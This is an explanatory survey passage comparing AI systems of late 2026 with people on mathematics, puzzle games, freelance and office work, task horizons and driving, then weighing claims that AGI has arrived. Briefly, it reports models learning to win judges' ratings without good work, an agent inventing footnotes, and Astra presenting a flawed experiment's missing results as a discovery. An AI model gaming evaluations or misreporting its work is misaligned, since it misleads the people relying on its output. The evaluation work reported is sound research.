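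Twenty-five winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published a declaration on September 11, 2026, before the largest of these results. Tao (2026) posted it as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. The medallists accepted that AI could now solve major problems in many fields, but objected that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for the real goal of understanding.

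In the past, solving a famous problem was a good sign that someone had found a new idea. Other mathematicians would spend years discussing and simplifying that idea, until students could learn it from a textbook. The medallists fear that companies producing solutions quickly will leave nobody to do this work, and that young mathematicians will lose the problems they use to develop their skills.

Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, agrees that understanding is what matters but thinks the objections will seem weaker over time. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), he argues that mathematicians have repeatedly changed their minds about what counts as understanding. They already accept the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose proof runs to thousands of pages, too many for any one person to absorb fully.

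That precedent makes it easier to accept a proof that nobody has read in full, but it doesn't answer the worry about learning from one, because people wrote the classification and somebody once understood each part. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Aaronson (2026) writes that he knows of no direct practical use for any of the October results. He expects that mathematicians who understood the new ideas in them could do many new things, some of them practical. He adds that people could instead leave the understanding to AI as well.

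The medallists' distinction also limits what djbinder's count of solved problems can show. Machines have overtaken people at finding proofs, probably the part of mathematics that people most admired. But mathematicians also decide which questions are worth asking and explain the answers to one another, and the count doesn't measure either skill.

### Why some skills went first

A machine beat the world chess champion before any robot could clear a table as well as a child. In the 1980s, the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that tasks people find hard are often easy for machines, and vice versa, which became known as Moravec's paradox. He explained that seeing and moving feel effortless to us because our ancestors spent hundreds of millions of years getting better at them, even though they require an enormous amount of processing. Abstract reasoning is recent, and people are not especially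 good at it.

A task can seem to demand great intelligence merely because human brains are badly suited to it. Newman (2025) argues in *We're Finding Out What Humans are Bad At* that AI advances fastest when engineers find unnatural ways of doing things. Deep Blue, for example, played chess by examining about 200 million positions a second.

Moravec's paradox explains less well the order in which machines have caught up with people since 2012. Vision is among the oldest animal abilities, yet machines matched trained people on ImageNet about a decade before they overtook mathematicians. The network that started the rapid progress had learned from over a million labelled pictures. There is no comparable collection of recordings of what hands feel and how they move as they tie a shoelace. The supply of training data seems to matter at least as much as how long ago a skill evolved.

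Machines can train almost without limit on verifiable tasks, whose results a computer can check quickly and reliably. Reinforcement learning needs a score for every attempt, and a model may make millions of attempts. In Go, the rules determine who has won. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero started with only the rules, played 4.9 million games against itself in three days, and then won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated Lee Sedol. In mathematics, a checker such as Lean can accept or reject a model's proof without a person reading it.

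Most work has no such checker. It may take years to find out whether a business plan was good, and if it fails, experts may disagree about why. Developers can train a model on the opinions of human judges, or of other models, but judges are slow and expensive, and a model can learn to produce work that they rate highly but that isn't good. Some physical tasks are easy to check but slow to attempt. A camera can show whether a robot has put a cup on a shelf, but the robot can make five million attempts in three days only in a simulation, which never matches the real world exactly.

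Machines need more than a fast way to check results to overtake people at a skill. Chess always had one, but machines still took half a century to surpass human players because the early programs didn't learn from their games and computers were slow. Recent progress in mathematics has been fast because researchers combined automatic checking with models that had already learned a great deal from human writing.

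Verifiable tasks also dominate the historical record partly because researchers can measure performance on them. With a rating list or a proof checker, researchers can date when machines overtook people to within a year or so. If a machine became a better judge of character than any person, it might take a long time to establish that. AI research includes both kinds of task. Researchers can use a program to measure whether a change makes a model train faster, but not to determine which research question deserves a laboratory's next two years.

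## How do the strongest systems of late 2026 compare with people?

The strongest AI models available to the public in late 2026 are Claude Fable 5.2, from Anthropic, and GPT-6.2 Astra, from OpenAI. They share the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. But when the research group that compiles the index gave them its own everyday work, neither met the standard it sets for employees, according to Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

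Other comparisons are just as uneven. Some cover models a few months older than these two, so the newest models may do somewhat better than these figures.

### Unfamiliar games

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small puzzle games without instructions. Each game shows a grid of coloured squares and accepts a few kinds of action. The player has to discover the rules and the goal by trying things. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* says that the organisation behind the benchmark tested about 500 members of the public, without selecting them for skill at puzzles. ARC Prize paid them $115 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they completed.

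A system scores 100% on ARC-AGI-3 only if it completes every level of every game in no more actions than the human baseline (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*). The baseline for each level is the median number of actions among players who completed it. A typical person would therefore score less than 100%, because about half of those who completed a level needed more actions than the median.

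When the benchmark launched in March 2026, the best model scored 0.51%. By July an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had reached 7.8%. In September GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% under the same conditions, and 99.9% in a setup that let it keep its reasoning from one move to the next. In another run with that setup, Astra scored 98.6%, beat the human baseline on 96% of levels, and used about half as many actions on average.

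Astra's two scores differ because ARC Prize used two harnesses. A harness is the software that passes information between a model and a test. Each move is a separate request to the model, and in the standard harness the model keeps only the notes it writes from one move to the next. The other harness, the Provider Adapter, also preserves the model's hidden reasoning and condenses the record of the game when it gets too long.

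| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Letting a model keep its reasoning helped far more than having it reason more. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 34 points higher with the adapter and no extra reasoning than with maximum reasoning in the standard harness. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model had got past the first level on the official leaderboard. GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels once it could keep its reasoning and condense its history.

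The Provider Adapter gives the fairer comparison with people, who also remembered their earlier thinking. The standard harness is better for comparing models from different companies because it treats them all alike. TNW admits that its coverage mixed the two by comparing Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. The like-for-like improvement, from 7.8% to 62.7%, is still very large for two months.

A harness can also supply part of the method for solving a problem. Zeng and colleagues built one that makes a model write a game's rules as a program, check the program against what happens, and use it to plan. With this harness and no change to their weights, two older Claude models scored 99% on the public games. Astra seems to have needed less help. ARC Prize found that it invented its own compact notation for each game's objects and rules, then used the notation to plan its moves.

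This is good evidence that a machine can work out an unfamiliar system in fewer attempts than an ordinary adult. It doesn't show that Astra is a more efficient learner by Chollet's definition, which also counts the practice a system had before the test, because Astra's training was far more extensive than any person's education. The baseline is also weak evidence of how skilled players would do, since ARC Prize recruited ordinary people who were new to the games.

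The games also have fixed rules and a definite end, unlike most problems at work. GPT-6.2 Astra has scored 100% with the adapter, according to Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, so the games won't be useful for comparing future models for much longer.

### Freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index compares AI agents' work with that of paid freelancers on 240 projects in fields such as architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. Its main measure is the automation rate, the share of projects on which human evaluators find the agent's work at least as good as the freelancer's.

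In October 2025 the best agent scored 2.5%. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, Claude Opus 4.6 later reached 4.2%, Claude Opus 4.8 reached 8.3% and Claude Fable 5 reached 15.8%. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reports 41.3% for Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. The best score therefore rose more than sixteenfold in 13 months.

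A better setup for the agents explains part of the earlier rise, from 4.2% to 15.8%. For the round that included Fable 5, the Center for AI Safety gave each agent up to 24 hours per project, a powerful graphics chip when it needed one and a computer with more than 30 professional programs. It also added a second agent to criticise the first one's work, because agents tend to overrate what they produce. The result is still real, since people also use good software and ask colleagues for comments.

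Often only someone who knows the work can see the failures. One client wanted a 3D model of an engagement ring with a different cut of stone. Fable 5's version looked much better than earlier attempts, but on close inspection the prongs holding the stone were crude. For a bathroom redesign, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture it had made with an image generator. The 3D model that the picture was supposed to show was misshapen and had no surface textures.

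AI systems also struggle to notice such faults. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and adjusted it to agree with human evaluators on older models. On newer models, the judge gave GPT-5.5 a score of 17.9%, almost three times the 6.3% from human evaluators. Catching the fake bathroom picture required opening the 3D file and looking around, which takes the same skill with professional software that the agents lacked.

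A rate of 41.3% corresponds to 99 of the 240 projects. With that many projects, chance alone could move the figure by about six points either way. A second competent freelancer would probably lose some comparisons with the first, so the human level on this index is below 100%, though it isn't clear how far. Still, 41.3% is almost certainly below professional level, because a freelancer who delivered substandard work on more than half of their projects would soon run out of clients.

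### Office work at Epoch AI

Epoch AI's staff study trends in AI, so their work is mostly research, writing, data analysis and graphic design. In February 2026 one of them, Anson Ho, tried to get AI agents to do three of his own tasks, which he describes in Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026). All three attempts failed:

- **Rebuilding an interactive website for an economic model.** Claude Code produced a working site quickly, but many of its predictions were badly wrong.
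- **Writing an article from supplied data.** After two rounds of feedback, with about 40 comments in all, the draft from Claude Opus 4.5 still had so many small errors that Ho would rather have started again.
- **Moving a finished article from Google Docs to a newsletter site.** ChatGPT's browsing agent copied the main text but made up the footnotes.

The third task took Ho about two hours and required no expertise, yet he found the agents very bad at it. Agents have since become better at using computers. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark of computer tasks that gives partial credit, compared with 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra also took about 40 minutes per task, compared with 75 for Sol. The scores have no human baseline, so they show progress but not how close Astra is to a competent office worker.

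Epoch AI then turned Ho's experiment into a regular test. In October it gave six models 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Staff graded the results against the requirements they would expect a human employee to meet. The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of those requirements on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*).

They warn that meeting 65% of the requirements doesn't put a model two-thirds of the way to doing the job, because those may be the easy ones. In one research task, Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models but set the limit on their output too low, so 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. Astra presented the missing answers as an important discovery about what the models couldn't do, whereas a careful researcher would have raised the limit and rerun the experiment.

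Fable 5.1 had trouble with taste. Given many examples of Epoch AI's house style, it produced a chart with more information than a reader could absorb, while a human designer made a simple one. But on a more basic charting task, it usually produced an acceptable result on the first try. Epoch AI dropped that task from the test and now partly automates it.

In the November round, Hong found that GPT-6.2 Astra again averaged 65%, while Fable 5.2 scored 17 points more. The two models roughly tie on the group's benchmark index, so this large gap is a good reason not to infer a model's value at work from its benchmark scores. Two Claude models analysed a data centre to the standard of a contractor. On research tasks, models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempt and had trouble telling which findings mattered. They also preferred their own work to better work by people.

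Epoch AI is a small organisation, and a few tasks from its staff can't represent office work in general. Its standard is also demanding, because even a good employee's first draft often needs revision. But one advantage over most benchmarks is that the graders needed the work done and knew what they would accept from a colleague. The results suggest that the best models are useful assistants for this kind of work but still need someone competent to check what they produce.

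### Technical tasks that take a week

Models do much better on long technical tasks when a program can check the result. According to a report by The Information, cited by Faisal, METR's November 2026 update (Kinniment and colleagues) found that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that take a person about a work week. The length of the tasks models can complete, called the time horizon, has been doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold each year.

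That is roughly what one would expect from METR's earlier measurements. The horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, released about seven months before Astra, was around 12 hours. Doubling every 3.6 months for seven months would raise it to about 46 hours. This agreement only loosely supports the new figure, because METR changed its set of tasks between the two measurements and the older estimate was very uncertain.

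If Astra's 50% horizon is a work week, it would fail about half of the tasks that long. An engineering firm could still find the model very useful, since it can run the model several times and use a program to pick out a working result. The firm couldn't do this for work that a program can't check.

Models did worse on the tasks in the update that called for judgement. Besides failing to design a test that METR's staff would use, they were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America. Scoring arguments only requires recognising good reasoning, not producing it, and models that can't do that reliably will have trouble telling which of their own ideas are worth pursuing.

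METR (2026) had noticed a similar weakness in June, when it evaluated Claude Mythos 5, another Anthropic model. METR gave the model 38 of its hardest software tasks, and Mythos 5 completed some that every public model METR had tested before had failed. But it occasionally misread subtle instructions, and on a more open-ended research task it made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritize. METR concluded that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate advanced research projects lasting several weeks.

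The same evaluation shows how quickly models are outgrowing their tests. METR said its tasks were not hard enough to put an upper limit on what Mythos 5 could do. When it assessed Mythos 5.1 in September, METR (2026) relied mainly on background trends and on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, and ran only a few tests of its own.

A work-week horizon also doesn't carry over to other occupations. On the Remote Labor Index, the Center for AI Safety found that models were no less likely to succeed at projects that had taken freelancers longer. Current models finish in minutes some digital art or programming that would take a person hours. They fail at other work that a skilled person does quickly, such as transcribing music or testing whether a video game plays well.

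### Shorter horizons inside OpenAI and Google

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, estimates that the 80% horizon on real work is 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Benchmark-based figures for the same models are roughly nine hours and six hours, or 33 and 41 times as long.

Those longer figures in Naam's comparison come from an extrapolation that converts scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index into METR horizons, not from METR's own measurements. A small error in the conversion can produce a large error in the estimated horizon, because a modest rise on the index corresponds to a doubling of the horizon.

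The ratio also depends on which model's benchmark result is used. In a second comparison, Naam uses the most capable model available on September 1, with an estimated 80% horizon of 26.7 hours, and the ratios rise to 133 for OpenAI and 177 for Google. The 26.7-hour estimate is hard to reconcile with METR's later result. If the 50% horizon is about 40 hours, an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours would be two-thirds as long, whereas Opus 4.6's 80% horizon was only a tenth of its 50% horizon. At a tenth of 40 hours, the 80% horizon would be four hours, about 15 times OpenAI's 16 minutes.

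Naam also responds to critics who raise the problem of impossible tasks. METR's tasks are supposed to be solvable, but an employee may ask a model for something that can't be done, perhaps because a file is missing or the idea doesn't work. If a tenth of the tasks inside a company were impossible, the model would have to succeed at 89% of the possible ones to succeed at 80% overall. With a curve as flat as the one for Opus 4.6, this alone would cut the 80% horizon by about two-thirds. If a fifth were impossible, the model could reach 80% only by never failing at the rest, so no task would be short enough.

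If a tenth of the tasks are impossible, correcting for them would reduce the ratio from 15 to about five. Nobody outside the companies knows the right correction, so the gap could plausibly be fivefold or fortyfold, though it seems fairly certain that there is one. Differences this large between kinds of work are not unusual. Ho cites an earlier METR finding that horizons for tasks that involve looking at a screen and clicking were 40 to 100 times shorter than the headline figures.

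It is less clear whether the gap is growing. Naam argues that it is, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than benchmark-based forecasts implied. But Ho reports that horizons for using a screen had been growing about as fast as METR's main ones. Four months of data from one company is too little to show which pattern is normal. Naam also had little data from Anthropic, whose model did best on Epoch AI's office tasks, so his figures may understate what the best available model can do at work.

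### Driving and handling objects

Machines compare well with people in at least one physical skill, driving. The AGI Society cites research by Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities. In a 2025 paper, Kusano and colleagues at Waymo compared the taxis' crashes over 56.7 million miles with those expected of human drivers in the same areas. They found that the taxis had about 85% fewer crashes that caused serious injury or death, and 92% fewer that injured pedestrians.

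Over that many miles, chance is unlikely to explain the results. But Waymo chooses where its cars operate and maps the streets beforehand, so the results may not hold on a snowy mountain road. The human drivers in the comparison also include drunk, tired and reckless ones, who cause a disproportionate share of serious crashes. Careful drivers would be a tougher standard, but passengers can't always choose a careful driver.

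Waymo's driving system is specialised, like a chess program, so its record doesn't show that a general model such as Astra can drive. OpenAI's launch results for Astra include computer-aided design, in which a model draws parts on a screen, but no physical tasks.

There is much less evidence on robots. *OpenAI's Agents Now Accelerate the Lab's Own Research* (Linford, 2026) reports that independent evaluators had given Astra a robot arm by early September. A demonstration with one arm would be much less demanding than the coffee test, which Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak proposed and the AGI Society includes in its list. In that test, a robot has to enter an unfamiliar house and make a cup of coffee, so it must find the machine, the cups and the water and deal with any obstacles. Most adults could do it. Cooks, nurses and plumbers need at least this kind of ability, and general-purpose machines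 have not yet shown it.

### Learning from months of experience

A new employee who is mediocre in the first week may be very good after six months, because they have learned which colleague to ask, which customers complain and which instructions to ignore. Current models learn a great deal in training, but developers normally fix a model's weights before release, so anything it learns on the job has to go into notes or into the text it reads each time.

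Developers are improving these substitutes. Earlier OpenAI models had to summarise their work when a long task reached the limit of how much text they could read at once, and each summary could lose details such as why a fix had failed. OpenAI now lets Astra keep notes during a long programming job and search the earlier record for anything the notes left out. Astra scored 96.3% on a test of finding particular items in very long texts, compared with 73.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

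These results concern retrieval, which is only part of learning from experience. A system can retrieve a record of its past mistakes and still repeat them. ARC-AGI-3 tests learning, and Astra's results on it are excellent, but each game is short. A proper comparison would give a model and a new employee the same job for several months and measure how much each improved, but companies replace their models so often that the model might be out of date before the test ended.

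Two pieces of indirect evidence suggest that experienced staff keep an advantage that models can't yet get from reading documents, though neither measures how large it is. People who already know a project are quicker than the newcomers METR uses for comparison. The models Epoch AI used had plenty of examples of its house style but still didn't pick up what a designer there had learned.

### Comparison by area

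The table compares AI with people skilled at each task, except where the evidence concerns ordinary adults or average drivers.

| Area | AI compared with people | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Proving open mathematical conjectures | Above | 32 of the 100 most-discussed problems resolved in six months |
| PhD-level science questions | Above | Astra scored 96% on GPQA Diamond; experts average about 70% |
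| Unfamiliar puzzle games | Above ordinary adults | Fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels |
| Driving in mapped cities | Above average drivers | About 85% fewer serious crashes, by a specialised system |
| Software tasks a program can check | Near | Horizon of about a work week |
| Basic charts and data-centre analysis | Near | Epoch AI partly automates the first; two models matched a contractor at the second |
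| Freelance projects | Below | 41.3% at least as good as the professional's |
| Research, writing and design at Epoch AI | Below | No model met the employee standard |
| Judging arguments and designing AI tests | Below | Models trailed people at the first; METR found none of the designs useful |
| Household and manual work | Probably below | Few direct comparisons |
| Improving at a job over months | Probably below | Indirect evidence only |

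## Do today's systems have human-level intelligence?

Two people can accept every result in that comparison and still disagree about whether the best models have human-level intelligence. They may care about different abilities, or require different levels of performance in each one.

### The argument in Nature

The best-known argument that machines have already reached human-level intelligence is older than Astra. In February 2026, Chen, Belkin and colleagues concluded in a *Nature* comment, "Does AI already have human-level intelligence?", that the leading language models had general intelligence.

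Chen and colleagues (a philosopher, a linguist and two data scientists) think the reasoning people use to judge one another should also apply to machines. We can talk to a colleague, watch her solve problems and conclude that she understands chemistry without examining her brain, because nothing else explains what we see so well. Philosophers call this inference to the best explanation.

To have general intelligence, on their account, a system must be more than superficially competent in many areas, such as mathematics, language, science and practical reasoning. It doesn't have to be perfect, since nobody expects an ordinary physicist to match Einstein. It also doesn't have to do everything humans can do, because no individual human can.

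Chen and colleagues don't believe there is a sharp line to cross, so they look for increasingly demanding evidence. Johnson, in an article for the University of California, describes their three levels:

- **Turing-test level:** basic literacy and adequate conversation.
- **Expert level:** gold medals at olympiads, PhD-level problem-solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning.
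- **Superhuman level:** revolutionary scientific breakthroughs.

They judged that the leading models had reached the expert level. Few people make a revolutionary breakthrough, so failing to make one would not show that a machine lacks general intelligence. Models have since solved many famous mathematical problems, so the case is stronger than it was in February, though mainly in mathematics.

The weak point in this argument is the comparison with how we judge people. A short conversation tells us a lot about a person because human abilities tend to occur together. Machines' abilities are so uneven that we need to see a machine do many more things before drawing the same conclusion, and requiring this isn't prejudice.

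### Bodies, goals, patterns and strange errors

Chen and colleagues reply to ten objections, and some of the replies are much better than others. Several philosophers criticised them in the discussion under *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a Daily Nous news item about the article.

One old objection is that language models are "stochastic parrots", which recombine patterns from their training text without understanding them. If so, they should fail at new problems. Chen and colleagues replied that the evidence increasingly went against this. That evidence has since become much stronger, because models have solved problems that nobody had solved before, so the solutions were not in any training text.

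The philosopher Tim Maudlin raises a deeper version of the objection. An enormous look-up table that listed a suitable reply to every possible typed conversation would pass any test that uses a keyboard, but nobody would call it intelligent. Maudlin concludes that we have to consider what we know about how a system works as well as its output. He is right that intelligence can't simply *mean* producing the right output. But a look-up table doesn't plausibly explain how a system produced a new proof, because somebody would have had to find the proof before putting it in the table.

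Chen and colleagues argue that intelligence doesn't require a body. They say that we would call an alien intelligent even if it spoke to us only by radio, and that the physicist Stephen Hawking's physical limitations did not make him less intelligent. The philosopher Daniel Story finds something "shifty" in this argument. Chen and colleagues begin with a common definition of general intelligence as the ability to do "almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do", and some of those tasks involve controlling a body. They then dismiss the demand for a body as biased towards humans, although their own definition is about humans. The alien may well be intelligent, but that doesn't show that it can do almost everything a human mind does.

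Another objection is that models don't set their own goals. Chen and colleagues compare them to the Oracle of Delphi, which answered only when someone asked, and say that intelligence doesn't require autonomy. Will Conner, who describes himself as no expert, thinks this dismisses the objection too quickly. He considers it plausible that general intelligence includes forming new goals in unfamiliar situations and adapting one's plans to pursue them. Agents have narrowed this gap, because they now choose many of their intermediate goals. A user still normally sets the overall goal, but most employees also get theirs from someone else.

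Another objection is that models hallucinate, meaning that they present false statements as fact. Chen and colleagues answer that people also have false memories and assert them confidently. Elisa Freschi, another philosopher, objects that models make completely different kinds of mistake from people. According to a further comment, the difference matters because a professor can tell you roughly which questions she is likely to get wrong, whereas a model's errors are hard to predict. This seems to me a weak argument against intelligence but a strong one against treating a model as equivalent to a person with the same average score, because whoever checks the model's work doesn't know where to look.

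### What Brockman and Huang claimed

Brockman's claim about Astra was more cautious than the headlines. At the launch briefing he called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era", according to the report that Siegler quotes. In the Stratechery interview he said the decisive model might be the one before or after Astra, but he expected that somewhere in there "we're going to cross most people's AGI threshold". That is a prediction about people's opinions, so a survey could test it but wouldn't measure what Astra can do.

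The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) reports that he used the definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter, while the AGI Society found that he specified none. If he meant the charter's definition, which requires outperforming humans at most economically valuable work, the claim was premature. Astra matched or beat the freelancer on only about 21% of projects in the Remote Labor Index, which excludes physical work.

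Huang's post on September 6 had no such hedges. He was replying to Chase Lochmiller, whose company built OpenAI's data centre campus in Abilene, Texas, and who had called the town the birthplace of AGI. The Next Web points out that Nvidia had sold the chips used to train Astra and had invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February. That financial interest is a reason to want evidence for Huang's claim, though it doesn't make the claim false. He gave very little evidence beyond the number of chips.

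It was also his second such announcement of the year, as TechSpot (2026) noted. In the first, according to R&D World, he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that an AI agent would count as AGI if it created an app that was briefly worth a billion dollars. He put the odds of 100,000 such agents building a company like Nvidia at zero. If "AGI has arrived" is compatible with those odds, the claim means much less than most readers would suppose.

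### The ten tasks

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the AI industry, replied to Huang within hours. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* quotes him saying Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions" and was attempting "a takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat".

Marcus pointed to a standard of his own, ten tasks from a bet he made in December 2024 with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher. Under the bet, an AI system would have to do the following:

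- follow a new film, and explain its plot and the characters' motives
- do the same for a new novel
- write short biographies without making anything up
- write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases
- learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours
- write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language
- turn mathematical proofs written for people into a form that a computer can check
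- write books good enough for a Pulitzer Prize
- write screenplays good enough for an Oscar
- make scientific discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize.

The pass mark is eight. Three of the tasks are at the level of a major prize, so a system that did all the others would score seven and fail. Probably no human has ever been able to do eight. Passing would therefore be excellent evidence of general ability, but a system could fail and still be as capable as almost anyone alive.

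Machines have made obvious progress on some of the tasks. Astra's results on unfamiliar puzzle games are encouraging for the video game task, though commercial games are far more complicated. OpenAI also used Astra to put a long mathematical proof into checkable form. Other tasks will be hard to score even if everyone agrees about the work, because they require a judgment, such as whether a book is good enough for a Pulitzer.

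The AGI Society included the ten tasks in a table that compares Astra with tests proposed since 1950. For Turing's imitation game, the Society could cite only evidence from earlier GPT models, and nobody had directly tested Astra on some of the other abilities researchers have proposed as parts of general intelligence. The Society also noted that no test of AGI is generally accepted. The table doesn't refute either man's announcement, but it shows that both men made their announcements before anyone had done much of the testing.

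### Jagged AGI

Ethan Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship, takes a position between Huang's and Marcus's in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026). He counts an AI as AGI if it matches most human experts at "most intellectual tasks you can do with a computer". He admits that this definition excludes dealing with the physical world and with other people, and therefore most actual jobs. By this standard he considers Claude Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI, or what he calls jagged AGI.

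Before Fable's release, he asked it to turn his tiny keyboard, which had lights, a knob and a joystick, into a game console. As far as he could tell, there were no public instructions for doing this. Fable studied the keyboard's two control apps to learn how the hardware worked, then wrote six playable games on its first try.

Mollick also asked Fable to launch a business that would make at least $20,000 in a year and take no more than 20 minutes of his time a month. Fable considered 22 ideas and proposed a newsletter telling equipment sellers which parks and water projects local governments were planning. It read the agendas of 201 cities and counties for the first issue. Mollick thought the plan would have been impressive from a team of his MBA students, but he stopped before launching it, so we don't know whether Fable could have run the business.

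The gaps were clearest when Mollick had Fable recreate a famously difficult literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. The first version was accurate but joyless, and the next was a children's game about ringing bells. Fable also wrote confident interpretations of poems without taking into account what Auden had said about them. It fixed each problem within minutes of Mollick's complaint, but found none of them itself.

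This is one person's experience with tasks he chose, and he didn't do a blind comparison of the results with an expert's. But Epoch AI's graders found much the same weakness when they gave models their own office work. A model with this weakness can correct almost any fault someone points out but can't find the fault on its own, so it makes an excellent assistant but would be a poor replacement for the person who finds the faults.

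Duraisamy had reached a similar view in February in *Artificial [jagged/operational] General Intelligence is here*. He added "operational" to mean that we should judge systems by what they do, without speculating about how closely they resemble us inside. The label "jagged" is useful because it makes the unevenness explicit, but it can obscure whether that unevenness hardly matters or prevents a system from doing most jobs.

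### Do gaps in memory and learning disqualify a system?

Models need far more data than people to learn most things. *35 thoughts about AGI and 1 about GPT-5* gives the example of a teenager who learns to drive in under 100 hours, while Waymo's vehicles have needed millions. Chen and colleagues reply that a chess master who took ten years to reach that standard plays as well as one who took a year. They also argue that the comparison with children leaves out the billions of years of evolution that prepared the child's brain for learning. Evolution helps explain the difference but probably doesn't remove it. The human genome holds less than a gigabyte of information, so evolution can't have passed on nearly as much detail as a model's training text contains.

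The chess reply works for learning that happens before release, because a developer can pay for a long training run once and then sell the finished skill to millions of customers, who don't care how long the training took. The reply doesn't help with what a model must learn after release, such as how a particular firm deals with a difficult client. There aren't a million examples of that to train on, so the firm needs somebody who can learn from a few.

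Brockman says that if a model can learn from you and adapt to your needs, it doesn't matter whether its memory is in its weights or in notes it writes to itself. That seems right in principle, but researchers have barely begun to measure whether notes are good enough for months of work.

A severe memory problem doesn't prove a lack of intelligence. Henry Molaison, an American who could form almost no new long-term memories after brain surgery in 1953, still scored above average on intelligence tests, though he needed care for the rest of his life. A model's poor memory can likewise reasonably count as a disability rather than a lack of intelligence. But human-level AI has to do the thinking tasks that people do, including learning an unfamiliar job, so a model that can't learn one as well as people can still falls short of human level.

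### Can several systems count as one?

Within days of the claims about Astra, OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations that describe moving fluids. The AGI Society points out that a more capable internal model found the proof, and that Astra formalised and verified it. This limits how much the proof supports Brockman, because it is evidence of what OpenAI can build but doesn't show that Astra could have found it.

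The argument in Nature has a similar problem. GPT-4.5 passed the Turing test, but other models won the gold medals at the mathematical Olympiad. Talking about "current LLMs" makes it easy to credit a single system with results that different systems achieved.

People make the same mistake in the other direction when they compare one machine with a composite human who can do surgery, translate Finnish and win a chess tournament. A fair comparison sets one system against one person, or all systems against all people, depending on the question. An economist estimating how much human work machines could take over may count the abilities of every available system, but someone claiming that a particular model is AGI may count only the abilities of that model.

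However, what counts as one system isn't always obvious. Duraisamy argues that a modern model comes with software for planning, running code and searching for information, and that critics should judge the model and this software together. People use calculators and search engines too, so this is reasonable. I would count several programs as one system if a user can give them a task without knowing which program will do it, and the programs can share information. A driving program and a mathematics program owned by the same company don't meet that standard, because neither can use the other's information.

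### Do critics move the goalposts?

People often stop regarding an ability as a sign of intelligence once a machine has it, a tendency researchers call the AI effect. The historian Pamela McCorduck described it as a recurring pattern in the field, and a remark by the computer scientist Larry Tesler is often paraphrased as "AI is whatever hasn't been done yet." Reading printed text aloud and recognising speech were once central problems in AI and are now ordinary phone features.

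Pride may explain some of this, but people can also learn from a machine's success that a test never measured what they thought. Before Deep Blue, it was reasonable to expect that a program that could beat the world chess champion would reason well in general. Deep Blue turned out to be good only at chess, so it was sensible to stop using chess as a test of general intelligence.

Raising the bar is justified, then, if the machine passed the old test without having the ability the test was meant to detect. People should also be able to pass the new test, at least if the question is whether machines have reached the human level. Asking a model to improve at a job over several months meets both conditions, but requiring it to win a Nobel Prize fails the second, because most physicists never win one.

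Forrester accuses Marcus of moving the goalposts. Marcus had helped write the definition of AGI based on ten mental abilities that Hendrycks and colleagues published in October 2025, and after Huang's post he turned to the ten tasks, several of which look more like tests of superintelligence. But the bet on those tasks is almost a year older than the definition, so he didn't invent a harder test in response to Astra passing an easier one. A fairer complaint is that he has endorsed two standards of very different difficulty, which makes it unclear what would satisfy him.

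The standard for human-level intelligence can also be made easier to meet. Huang's billion-dollar app is a far easier target than anything in OpenAI's charter, and Mollick's definition leaves out most of what people do at work. Mollick acknowledges this, so readers can decide whether they care about the part that remains. Another advantage of the bet is that Marcus and Brundage set the tasks and the pass mark years before anyone could know the result.

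### A theorem about accurate, trusted reasoning

Some people think that mathematics rules out human-level AI altogether. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, prove something narrower, that no AI system can have all of the following properties:

- **Accuracy:** it never gives a wrong answer, though it may say "don't know".
- **Trust:** a given group of people assume that it is accurate.
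- **Human-level reasoning:** whenever a human can solve a problem and prove the solution correct, the system has at least some chance of solving it too.

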